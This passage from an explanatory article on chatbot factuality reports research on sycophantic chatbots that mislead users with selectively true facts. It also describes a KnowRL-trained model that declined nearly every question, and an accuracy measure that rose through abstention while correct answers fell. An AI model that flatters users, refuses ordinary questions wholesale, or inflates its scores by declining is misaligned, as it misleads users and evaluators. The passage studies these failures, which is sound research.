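Warning the user also helped but did not solve the problem. A user who knew that the chatbot might flatter her, and who estimated how often it did, became deluded less often. But for such a user, a chatbot that flattered her using only true facts did more harm than one that could invent them, perhaps because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

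The simulation by Chandra and colleagues shows that checking each claim is not enough, because the truth of individual statements is only a proxy for an accurate overall impression. This supports testing for sycophancy directly, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update. The simulation doesn't estimate how many real people a chatbot would mislead, because the researchers chose the numbers for illustration and the simulated user cannot consult a doctor or open another web page.

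### Milder training, abstaining and showing disagreement

Developers can also keep an imperfect reward and optimise it less, as Meta did with its 65% ceiling on win rates. Amatya and colleagues found that this can make a large difference when they repeated KnowRL. The model declined to answer nearly every question when they used the learning rate in the released code, which was ten times the published rate. Lowering the rate did not prevent this on its own, but when they also trained the model on examples first, it declined about 0.2% of questions.

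Milder training prevented a severe failure in this case but did not make the model more accurate than the base model on the common tests. It also requires someone to decide when to stop, usually by monitoring another proxy.

KnowRL's reward also shows how to encourage a model to abstain. A correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and declining earns 1. If the model is right with probability p, attempting an answer earns on average

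2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is less than 1 whenever p is below 2/3, so a model that is 60% likely to be right does better by declining. If declining earned nothing, the threshold would fall to 1/3. The points the designers choose therefore determine how cautious the model should be.

Abstaining can prevent false answers, but it can also make a score misleading. On 500 SimpleQA questions, KnowRL's published measure of accuracy, which ignores questions the model declined, rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. FAITH was also meant to reward appropriate refusals, but the retrained model almost never declined, although FAITH's own estimator classed 17–56% of the questions as ones the model couldn't answer.

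A model can abstain sensibly only if it can estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. Having a model abstain below a confidence threshold would therefore do little to stop it from confidently repeating a myth.

When pages conflict, a chatbot can report the disagreement instead of choosing one side. *ConflictScore* (2026) measures how well answers handle conflicting evidence by comparing each claim with each source separately. It gives every source equal weight, so an objection from a conspiracy website counts as much as one from a medical journal. In a small experiment, researchers had a model judge the sources' trustworthiness before rewriting its answers to TruthfulQA. The score rose from 85.03 to 85.19, or about one more correct answer per 600 questions.

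Treating all sources equally would help with magnets, because even a few critical pages would show the reader that the shops' claim is disputed. It could do harm with vaccines and autism, because nearly a third of the Dolma documents that take a side support a link. An answer that only reported the disagreement would make a debunked claim look like an open question.
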